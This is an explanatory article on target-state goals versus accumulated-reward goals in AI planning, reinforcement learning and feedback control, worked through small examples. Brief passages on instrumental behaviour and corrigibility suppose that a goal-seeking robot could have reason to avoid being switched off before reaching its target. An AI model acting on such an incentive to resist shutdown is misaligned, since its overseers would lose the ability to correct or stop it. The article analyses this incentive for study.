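# Goals as target states and goals as accumulated reward in theories of AI agents

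## Two ways to write down a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its goal is the standard for judging those choices. Researchers write goals down in two main ways. A *target-state goal* specifies a set of states of the world, any of which counts as success, such as the parcel being on the desk or the opposing king being in checkmate. A *reward-sum goal* assigns a number to every step, and the agent's aim is to make the total over time as large as possible.

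The word "goal" can mean either a target state or accumulated reward, sometimes within a single field. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) remarks that the word "lives a conflicted life" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. There it may mean getting the largest total reward or a concrete accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. The ambiguity matters because people who worry about advanced AI base predictions on the kind of goal they think an agent has. It seems that an agent with a target state could reach it and stop, while an agent that accumulates reward might always seek more.

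### The agent and its world

Both forms use the same model of an agent. At each step, the agent observes the *state*, a full description of its world at that moment, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and the process repeats. The starting state is s₀, the agent's action there is a₀, the next state is s₁, and so on. The sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … is a *history*. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that picks an action for each state, so π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s.

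The standard model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The designer therefore has to include in the state anything else that affects these probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip more as they wear down, for example, the state has to include the amount of wear.

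Many textbooks include the reward function in the MDP. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines the MDP with only states, actions, transition probabilities and a starting state, then adds a reward function separately to represent what a person wants. This separation makes the two forms easier to compare because the same MDP can be paired with either kind of goal.

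In symbols, a target-state goal is a subset G of S, and a history succeeds if it reaches a state in G. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, similarly define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent wants to achieve by its own action. The set usually has many members because most details of a state don't matter to the goal. For example, a target position for a robot's hand leaves the room's temperature unspecified. Rolf and Asada do not count increasing one's reward as a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no particular value to reach and so has no point at which it is achieved and ends.

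A reward-sum goal needs a *reward function* r, which gives a number r(s) for each state (in some versions the action counts too). The *return* of a history is the total of its rewards, often with later ones weighted less:

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + γ³ r(s₃) + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever. When actions have uncertain results, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as it can. Rewards can also be combined in other ways, such as by taking the average per step.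 The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed in this general form.

### A robot in five cells

We can compare the two forms in a very small world, where a robot starts in cell 0 of a row of five cells numbered 0 to 4. At each step the robot moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put, and its moves never fail. The state is the number of the robot's current cell.

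Suppose its designer wants it in cell 4. Written as a target state, this goal is G = {4}. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that ends there, and the shortest is "right" four times.

To write the goal as a reward sum, the designer might give the robot one unit of reward for every step it spends in cell 4 and none elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot arrives at step k and stays, its return is 0.9ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.9ᵏ⁺² + … = 0.9ᵏ / 0.1. The earliest it can arrive is step 4, which gives a return of 0.9⁴ / 0.1 = 6.56. Arriving one step later gives 5.90. The best policy therefore begins with the same four moves to the right.

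| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the target set? | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reward for a step spent there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The two formulations produce the same four moves only under certain conditions. A robot that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 for an hour and then goes to cell 4 has also reached the target. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, count this among the limitations of the plain target-state model, in which any two plans that achieve the goal are equally good, however wasteful one of them is. The four moves follow only if the planner also prefers short plans, as planners commonly do. The reward-sum robot hurries because of the discount factor. If it were scored by its average reward per step over an endless run, arriving after four steps or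 after four thousand would make no difference.

The two goals differ once the robot reaches cell 4. The target-state goal has been met, so the robot has succeeded whether it stays, leaves or goes back to cell 0. If it stands still, that is because its plan has no more steps. Under the reward-sum goal, staying is the single best choice. A robot that stays gets a return of 10, counted from its first arrival, while one that steps out to cell 3 and straight back gets 9.1.

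The contrast after arrival, at least in this world, reflects how the designer filled in each form at least as much as which form the designer picked. The designer could have given the unit of reward only once, on arrival, and made cell 4 a *terminal state*, one that the agent cannot leave and in which nothing more is gained or lost. The reward-sum goal, like the target-state goal, would then require nothing after step 4. Or the designer could have written the target as a condition on the whole history, "be in cell 4 at every step from the fourth on", which would require the robot to stay.

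In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) offer a way to keep the two apart, using the distinction in linguistics between an expression's form and its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. For goals in reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho take the meaning to be a preference ordering over policies, and reward to be part of the notation. Paying the robot 7 units per step in cell 4 instead of 1 changes every number in the bottom row of the table but not the ranking of policies, so by this test the goal is the same. The target-state goal and the original reward-sum goal differ in meaning. The target set {4} sorts policies into those that reach cell 4 and those that never do, whereas the discounted sum also ranks the successful ones by how soon they arrive and how consistently they stay.

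### Where each form is at home

Target states are the standard way to write goals in automated planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a description of the goal states and a list of operators that can change the world. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented an actual planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, success meant simply ending in a goal state. The survey is old, but it gives a fair idea of how standard this form had become. Haddawy and Hanks note that a goal also sets a horizon for the planner "beyond which planning is irrelevant".

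Feedback control, the engineering of thermostats and motor controllers, also works with desired values, called *set points*, such as a temperature or an angular velocity. Although these tasks have a target, they typically have no end. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, contrasts an agent that has to get to some location, and plans without considering what it will do afterwards, with the module that keeps a legged robot upright. That module cannot stop once it has achieved stability, because the robot would fall over.

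Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a broader version of the target-state idea. It defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. The definition does not require an internal representation of the target or a separate agent that does the optimizing.

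Reinforcement learning typically expresses goals as a sum of rewards, but it also uses target states. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) observes that standard models in the field treat all goals as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward, but that in practice researchers often regard highly rewarding states as end goals and states of high value as subgoals. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a branch of the field, trains agents to achieve particular outcomes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for problems where the aim is to reach the goal rather than to accumulate reward. Researchers have tried to design rewards to fit such problems, but an agent that maximises those rewards often fails to reach the goal, and the paper treats matching rewards to goals as an open problem.

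### Final and instrumental goals

This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between *final* and *instrumental* goals. People want a final goal (many authors write "terminal") for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. The LessWrong forum's entry *terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of getting into a car, which people do to drive somewhere and hardly ever for its own sake. The destination is the final goal and being in the car is an instrumental one.

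Both final and instrumental goals occur in each form. For a planner with the target {4}, being in cell 3 is an instrumental goal. In the reward-sum version, the table shows a reward of 0 for a step in cell 3 but a value of 9 for the cell, all of which comes from later rewards. Marklund and colleagues define the distinction this way, with reward representing final goals and value representing instrumental ones, and they show that a designer who confuses the two can get very bad results.

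Their example has three states. In the "common" state the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward per step, and the best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. Suppose the designer assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 because it leads to the terminal goal. If M is large and the waits are long, the agent maximizes this mistaken reward by entering the instrumental goal and staying there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

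The same mistake would not change the five-cell robot's behavior. If its reward in each cell were replaced by that cell's value, from 6.56 up to 10, it would still head for cell 4 and stay, because cell 4 has the highest value and nothing forces the robot to leave. The mistake causes trouble in the three-state world because the agent can visit the final goal only rarely but can linger at the instrumental one. The vocabulary also needs care, because the "terminal goal" in that world is a state the agent leaves at once and therefore not a terminal state.

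### Four questions about behaviour

Four predictions about agents' behaviour depend on the contrast between reaching a target state and accumulating reward. Each predicted difference might come from the form of the goal itself or from the designer's choices about whether value runs out, whether time matters, and how much value to assign to being switched off.

The five-cell example has already raised the question of what happens after an agent succeeds. Another question concerns *instrumental behaviour*, which means actions, such as gathering resources or staying in operation, that an agent takes because they help with some further goal. An agent seems to have endless use for such actions if it never stops receiving reward, but little use for them if it can reach its target in four moves.

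*Satisficing* means accepting an outcome that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. An agent with a target-state goal may not satisfice if it is unsure whether it has reached the target, even though every state in the target set is as good as any other. *Agent Design Space* describes a tutoring program whose simple goal is that a student should know some concept. The program can never be sure that the student knows it, so if it maximises the probability of success, it will keep teaching and testing as long as there is a slight chance that the student's errors reflect a misunderstanding and not fatigue or boredom.

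The remaining question is whether an agent can be *corrigible*, meaning that it neither resists nor seeks being switched off or corrected by its operators. Suppose an operator turns the robot off just after it has collected its first unit of reward in cell 4. If the designer rewards the robot for its position whether or not it is running, it loses nothing. If the designer rewards it only while it is running, it loses 9 of the 10 units it could have expected. With the target-state goal, switching the robot off in cell 4 does not affect the goal, but switching it off in cell 2 means failure, and a robot that could foresee this would have a reason to avoid being switched off there.

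## Target states in planning

A classical planner uses a *goal test* to check whether a state counts as success. An early example is STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a program for a robot that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. It represents each state as a list of logical statements, such as AT(B, b) for "object B is at place b". The goal is also a logical statement, and a state passes the test if a theorem-proving program can derive the goal from the list.

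Each action has a *precondition*, which must be true before the robot can take the action, and two lists of effects. The delete list contains the statements that the action makes untrue, and the add list contains those it makes true. Any statement on neither list carries over to the next state, so the programmer doesn't have to specify everything the action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Green required special axioms for this, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call the difficulty of specifying what stays the same the frame problem.

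Nilsson and Fikes work through a small example. The robot starts at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is for B to be at k and for C to be anywhere except c. The robot can go from one place to another, written goto(x, y), or push an object u from x to y, written push(u, x, y), if both it and the object are at x. Three actions are enough:

| Action | Robot | B | C | Goal test |
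|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c | fails |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c | fails |
| push(C, c, b) | b | b | b | fails |
| push(B, b, k) | k | k | b | passes |

STRIPS finds this plan partly by working backwards. It compares the initial state with the goal, picks push as the action whose add list could reduce the difference, and takes that action's precondition as a subgoal. The robot has to be at c to push C, so the program applies goto(a, c). Nothing yet determines where C should go, so the program leaves the destination open. It sets the destination to b only when it gets to object B, because the robot has to be at b to push B. The program exits once the goal test passes.

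Many other plans pass the same test. The robot could push B first and then C, which takes four actions: goto(a, b), push(B, b, k), goto(k, c) and push(C, c, d), where d is some other place. The goal test doesn't rank these plans, which is the limitation Haddawy and Hanks pointed out. STRIPS does use a scoring function, but only to choose which branch of the search to explore next.

The designer has to add a cost to rank the plans. If each action costs one unit, the three-action plan is best because no shorter one exists. But suppose the cost is physical effort, and pushing is much harder than moving freely. If d is right next to c and b is far away, the four-action plan could have a lower total cost. The target set is the same in both cases, so the robot's preference for one plan over the other comes entirely from the costs.

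### Goals about the whole history

A test on the final state can't express a goal such as "get B to k without ever putting C at b". Since the late 1990s, planning researchers have studied *temporally extended goals*, which are conditions on the whole history. They often write these goals in linear temporal logic, which adds words for time to ordinary logic. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses a version for finite histories, in which "until" is a basic operator and "eventually p" is short for "true until p". The two plans for moving B and C show how such goals can separate plans that the original test treats alike (d is a place other than b):

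| Goal | What the history must be like | Three-action plan | Four-action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually AT(B, k) | B is at k in at least one state | satisfies it | satisfies it |
| always not AT(C, b) | C is never at b | violates it | satisfies it |
| not AT(B, k) until not AT(C, c) | C leaves c before B gets to k | satisfies it | violates it |

"Eventually" is slightly weaker than a test on the final state. If the robot pushes B to k and then pushes it away again, the history satisfies "eventually AT(B, k)" but its last state fails the STRIPS test. The designer of the five-cell robot faced the same choice when deciding whether the robot had to stay in cell 4. Simple goals of this kind cover a lot of behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, builds its class of goals from instructions to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually, and chains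 these in sequence.

A designer can usually turn these goals back into target states by adding some memory to the state. For "C leaves c before B gets to k", the memory could be a flag that is set if B reaches k while C is still at c. The new target set contains the states that pass the original goal test and in which the flag is not set. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) translate goals in this way for a logic whose operators refer to the past, and existing planning programs then handle the translated goals about as well as ordinary ones. The method also works when actions have uncertain results. Chang and Bansal (2026) note in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that every goal in linear temporal logic reduces to reaching a target in a suitably enlarged MDP. Whether a goal is about states or about histories therefore depends a good deal on what the designer includes in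 the state.

### Uncertain actions and proper policies

If actions can fail, the planner needs a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. In 1962 Eaton and Zadeh studied how to catch a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. They treated the positions of pursuer and target as a single state, so that "caught" became a fixed destination. Later authors gave the problem other names. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth, "stochastic shortest path problem", in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, and that name is still used.

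A *stochastic shortest path problem* is an MDP with a target set and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Target states are terminal and cost nothing. The aim is to reach the target at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. If J\*(s) is that lowest cost starting from state s, then J\* is 0 in the target set, and everywhere else

J\*(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J\*(s′) ],

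where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the *Bellman equation*. It says that the cost from here is the cost of the best next action plus the expected cost from wherever that action leads.

Suppose the five-cell robot now has slippery wheels, so that each attempt to move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Each attempt costs 1. From cell 3 the equation gives J\*(3) = 1 + 0.2 × J\*(3), so J\*(3) = 1.25. Each of the four moves from cell 0 to the target has this same expected cost, so the expected cost from cell 0 is 4 × 1.25 = 5.

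A policy is *proper* if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, so "Always stay put" is improper. "Always move right" is proper, although no number of steps is guaranteed to be enough, because the chance that the robot is still stuck in a cell after n attempts is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed that, with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy that is also proper exists if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. The second condition holds automatically if every step outside the target set has a positive cost, since an agent that may never reach the target may accumulate cost forever. The result also allows negative costs, as long as both conditions hold.

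Without the condition on improper policies, the optimal policy may never reach the target. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, give an example with one state besides the target. The agent can wait there at a cost of a per step or move to the target at a cost of b. If a is positive, it should move. If a is zero and b is positive, the lowest-cost policy is to wait forever, at a total cost of 0. In this case the Bellman equation becomes J = min(J, b), and every number up to b is a solution, so a standard algorithm can settle on a wrong answer. If a is negative, waiting lowers the total cost without limit.

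Discounting, which has the same effect as a fixed chance of the run ending at each step, can cause similar trouble. Hansen (2012) points out in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that, with discounting, a policy that cycles forever has a finite cost, which may be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. For example, with a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, cycling forever costs 10. If the only way into the target is a single action that costs 12, a planner that minimises discounted cost will never take it, though it would take it at once without discounting. An agent with a target state may therefore have no reason to go there, depending on how its designer sets costs and discounting.

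Proper policies can also sensibly be ranked by criteria other than expected cost. In *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) give the example of an employee travelling to work. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train takes at most 40 minutes 99% of the time. An employee who wants the shortest average journey should drive, while one who needs at least a 95% probability of arriving within 40 minutes should take the train.

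To handle the 40-minute limit, Randour and colleagues add the time used so far to the state. The target becomes "at work, with no more than 40 minutes gone", and the planner maximises the probability of reaching it. The deadline makes the problem harder to solve. Planners can minimise expected time in polynomial time with a policy that depends only on the employee's current situation, but a policy for meeting the deadline may also have to depend on the time used so far. The deadline also adds states, absent from the original problem, in which more than 40 minutes have passed and the employee can no longer succeed.

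### Dead ends

A *dead end* is a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the target. Many real tasks have them. For example, a robot moving through a building might fall down a staircase and be unable to continue. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets out how planners should handle such states.

Dead ends cause little difficulty if some policy is certain to avoid them from the starting state, because the planner rejects any policy that risks one as having infinite expected cost. But suppose that every route to cell 4 carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of falling down the stairs. A robot that falls incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, so the most careful policy has infinite expected cost, and so does a reckless policy that falls half the time. The planner then needs another criterion to choose between them.

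One option is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the target. Write p\*(s) for the highest probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in the target set and 0 in a dead end, and elsewhere it satisfies

p\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p\*(s′).

Chang and Bansal give an example in which one action reaches the target with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and all other outcomes are dead ends. No policy is proper, so this isn't a stochastic shortest path problem, but the second action is clearly better. In their other example, one action leads straight to the target and another leads there through a long chain of intermediate states. Both succeed with certainty, so maximising the probability of reaching the target ranks them equally, as the STRIPS goal test does.

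This criterion also doesn't penalize delay. In the five-cell robot's slippery but otherwise safe corridor, p\* is 1 in every cell because the robot can always reach cell 4 eventually. Staying put for one step doesn't reduce that probability, so it also scores 1. A robot that picks any action with the top score at each step may therefore stay put forever. Planning algorithms for this criterion need an extra procedure to detect such traps.

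Kolobov and colleagues also consider assigning a finite penalty D to failure. In their example, someone has an expensive concert ticket but remembers the concert only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get them there, while a much cheaper airline flight has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs them only the price of the concert ticket, so they should take the airline flight.

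If a planner adds a cost of D whenever the agent enters a dead end, a state from which the agent could still reach the target can cost more than a dead end. For example, if a state's only action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the target with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise, the state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at a cost of D whenever the expected cost of going on would be D or more. This is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and leads straight to the target, so the problem becomes an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which the usual algorithms can solve.

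The choice of D can change the agent's behaviour completely, even when the target state stays the same. In another of their examples, the agent can take an action of cost 1 that has a 50% chance of reaching the target and otherwise leads to a dead end, or an action of cost 3 that reaches the target for certain. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + D/2. With D = 4, both options cost 3, so the planner ranks succeeding half the time and succeeding always equally. The lowest-cost choice is the certain action when D is above 4, the risky action when D is between 2 and 4, and giving up immediately when D is below 2.

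For cases where no finite penalty for failure seems right, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by probability of success and break ties by the expected cost of the successful runs. Their example is a group planning to climb Mount Everest, on the assumption that people place infinite value on their own lives. To compute the expected cost, a planner first finds p\*, the highest achievable probability of success, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then solves an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem with the dead ends removed and the transition probabilities adjusted to assume success.

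The Everest example works only if every failure is fatal. If the climbers could turn back for good, being safe at home would also be a dead end, because they could no longer reach the summit, and this criterion would rank it no higher than a fatal fall. Because the ordering is strict, the planner will also accept any increase in cost for any increase in the probability of success, however small.

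Within this approach, criteria differ in how they treat the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts the criterion of Kolobov and colleagues with one that also counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where success becomes impossible. Suppose that two routes up a mountain each succeed half the time. The first takes 10 days when it succeeds and one day when it fails. The second takes 9 days when it succeeds and 100 days when it fails. If only successful runs count, the second route is better, which is hard to defend if the time spent on failed attempts matters at all.

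Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem has a threshold above which any finite penalty D produces exactly the same optimal policies as giving strict priority to the probability of success. They knew of no principled way to find the threshold, but guessing worked well in practice. D = 500 gave the right policy in all 21 benchmark problems they tested, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. Solving the finite-penalty version was also at least ten times faster than solving the probability-first version. The gap was widest on problems where the agent could avoid dead ends, because the probability-first algorithm still had to check for traps.

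### Learning to reach a target

These planning methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. When it doesn't, it has to learn from experience, and the same conditions appear there too. In *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Guin and Bhatnagar (2025) prove that their algorithms converge if every policy is proper, and state that the results extend to the weaker conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Requiring every policy to be proper is a strong assumption because it rules out any world in which the agent can stand still indefinitely, including the five-cell corridor.

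Approximation can also lead to improper policies. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, describe a learner that keeps a probability distribution over how good each action is and updates it by requiring the estimates to satisfy the Bellman equation. When rewards are deterministic, the exact distribution gives no significant weight to improper policies. But it is hard to sample from, so Ho and colleagues require the equation to hold only approximately. The relaxed distribution can put a lot of weight on policies that never reach the target.

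Chang and Bansal study how an agent can learn to maximise its probability of reaching a target state. Earlier algorithms that were guaranteed to converge to the best policy had to estimate the transition probabilities first, which meant storing a number for every combination of state, action and next state. Their algorithm, Quasar, stores only an estimated success probability and a visit count for each combination of state and action. Quasar fixes the estimate at 1 in target states and 0 in other terminal states. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the highest estimate available in the next state. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version that makes these updates in reverse order at the end of each run needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best previous method.

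Quasar uses no discount factor. Its convergence proof relies instead on the expected time before a run ends, so every run has to end eventually, whatever the agent does. If the agent could stay in some regions forever, the designer first has to merge each of them into a single state. In the five-cell corridor, cells 0 to 3 would become one state, and the only action left would be the move into cell 4.

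## Set points in feedback control

A feedback controller repeatedly measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this process to explain what it means for a machine to have a purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

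Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement isn't directed towards any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose.

In *negative feedback*, the remaining error controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Some purposeful behaviour has no feedback while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for the snake to correct, so any signal from the frog has to come before the strike starts. A robot that carries out a STRIPS plan without checking the results also acts without feedback.

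Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the study of purpose had lost credibility mainly because people took purpose to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Negative feedback does not require this, because the error that guides each action already exists when the action starts.

### A thermostat loop

Consider a unit that can heat or cool a room and has a set point of 20°C. At each step it measures the temperature and subtracts 20 to get the error x. It then changes the temperature by an amount u = −kx, where k is a positive number known as the *gain*. Ignoring heat loss, the next error is

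x′ = x + u = (1 − k)x.

The gain determines how strongly the unit reacts to an error. The table shows the room's temperature when it starts at 12°C.

| Gain k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 21 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 32 | 2 | 47 | −20.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, the unit removes half the error at each step. If someone opens a window after step 4 and the room loses 3 degrees, the next temperatures are 18.25 and 19.1, and the room is soon close to 20 again. The controller needs no new plan because the same rule applies to the new error. A planner that had worked out the heating in advance (4 degrees, then 2, then 1 and so on) would have left the room about 3 degrees too cold.

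With a gain of 2.5, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light and swings further to each side until it misses. They compare it to what happens when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, lifts a glass of water. The hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Every row of the table has the same target, yet the system fails to reach it at this gain, so specifying a target does not guarantee success.

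The room may also settle at a temperature other than the set point. Suppose it loses 1 degree to the outside at every step and the gain is 0.5. At 18°C the error is −2, so the unit adds 1 degree, which replaces the loss and keeps the room at 18°C. An observer who didn't know about the heat loss might conclude that the set point was 18°C. Engineers commonly eliminate the gap between the room's temperature and the set point by making the controller respond to the running total of past errors as well as to the current error.

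### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A resting point is *stable* if a system that starts close to it stays close. It is *asymptotically stable* if the system also moves ever closer to it. In the room without heat loss, 20°C is asymptotically stable for any gain between 0 and 2. With a gain of 0.5, the error halves at each step but never reaches zero, so a designer who wants the room to reach its target has to specify a small range. From 12°C, the room comes within 0.1 degrees of the set point in seven steps.

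Calculating every possible path is often hard, but a *Lyapunov function* can show that a system approaches its target without that calculation. This function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path until the system reaches the target. For the thermostat, the square of the error, x², works because each step multiplies it by (1 − k)², which is less than 1 whenever the gain k is between 0 and 2. With a gain of 1.5, the temperature keeps crossing the set point, but x² falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. With a gain of 2.5, it rises from 64 to 144 and then 324.

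The controller doesn't have to compute the Lyapunov function. A ball rolling in a valley doesn't compute anything, but its total energy, potential plus kinetic, is a Lyapunov function because friction steadily reduces it until the ball comes to rest at the bottom. The ball's height alone isn't one, because it increases when the ball rolls up the far side.

The planner's lowest expected cost J\* has much the same property. If every step outside the target set has a positive cost, then J\* is zero at the target and falls, on average, with each step of an optimal policy. A sum of future costs can therefore also measure how far the agent is from the target.

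### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control theory also expresses some goals as sums. The best-known method of this kind is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. "Linear" means the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, and "quadratic" means the total to be minimized is built from squares.

The thermostat's room can serve as an example, with x as the error and u as the change the controller makes:

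- The state changes by x′ = x + u.
- Each step costs x² + u², so both error and effort are costly.
- The aim is the lowest total cost over an endless run, without discounting.

The Bellman equation gives the solution. Suppose that the lowest total cost from x has the form Px² for some number P. Then

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px / (1 + P). Substituting this into the equation gives P = 1 + P / (1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is the golden ratio, P ≈ 1.618, so the best action is u ≈ −0.618x. The regulator is therefore a thermostat with a gain of about 0.618, which comes from the optimization and was not chosen directly.

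| Step | Error x | Action u | Cost of the step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −6.18 | 138.20 | 138.20 |
| 1 | 3.82 | −2.36 | 20.16 | 158.36 |
| 2 | 1.46 | −0.90 | 2.94 | 161.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.43 | 161.73 |
| 4 | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 161.79 |

The total approaches 1.618 × 10² = 161.8, and the effort approaches zero. Removing the whole error at once would bring the total to 200, with 100 from the initial error and 100 from the effort.

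If we write the cost as a reward, −x² − u², the problem is an ordinary reward-sum goal. But no step can earn more than 0, so the return can't exceed 0. The agent achieves this maximum by being at the target and doing nothing, and more time or more powerful equipment would not improve on it. A goal of accumulating reward therefore doesn't always leave the agent with more to gain. Researchers have proposed similar set-point goals, called homeostatic goals, for AI agents.

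The designer could also add 1 to the reward at every step. The agent would then keep receiving reward at the target, as the five-cell robot does in cell 4, so its total would keep growing there instead of being capped at zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the constant adds 10 to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same as long as the run can't end.

The effort fades only if nothing disturbs the room. Suppose a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1 changes the temperature at every step. The best rule is still u = −0.618x, but the cost now averages 1.618 per step for as long as the system runs, because the disturbances keep moving the temperature away from the set point and the regulator has to keep correcting it.

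### Reading a goal off a control law

A designer normally starts with a cost and derives the control law, the rule that links each state to an action. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, notes that choosing the cost can be hard because it should reflect what the system is for and also lead to a simple law. The inverse problem is to find costs that would make a given law optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, solved it in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs.

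The thermostat shows what is at stake. Let the cost of a step be x² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. The same calculation as before gives P² = P + r and a best gain of k = 1/P. Working backwards from the gain,

r = (1 − k) / k².

A gain of 0.5 is thus optimal if r = 2, and a gain of one third if r = 6. A gain of 1.5 gives r = −0.22, which would mean rewarding effort, so no positive weights on error and effort make it optimal, even though it reliably brings the room to 20°C. A gain of 0.5 leaves errors of the same size at every step and uses a third of the effort. A system can therefore move dependably to a target without minimising any cost function of this kind.

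Kalman's own answer, for systems that change continuously, uses a quantity from classical engineering called the *return difference*. To measure it, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a signal of a given frequency and records what comes back at the other side of the cut. The return difference is the signal sent minus the signal returned, divided by the signal sent. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference also measures how far feedback reduces the effect of variations in a system's components, so under an optimal law feedback does not increase that effect at any frequency.

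Many useful controllers fail this test. For example, a pole whose tilt x changes at the rate x + u falls unless the controller acts through u. With u = −kx, any gain k above 1 keeps the pole upright, but only gains of 2 or more pass. At a gain of 1.5, the return difference at zero frequency has size 0.5, below the required 1.

Whether a control law counts as optimal can depend on how the modeller treats time. In a continuous-time model of the thermostat, where the temperature changes at the rate u = −kx, every positive gain k passes the test because this controller corrects continuously and doesn't overshoot. In a model with separate time steps, gains above 1 overshoot and fail. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* states a separate criterion for discrete-time systems.

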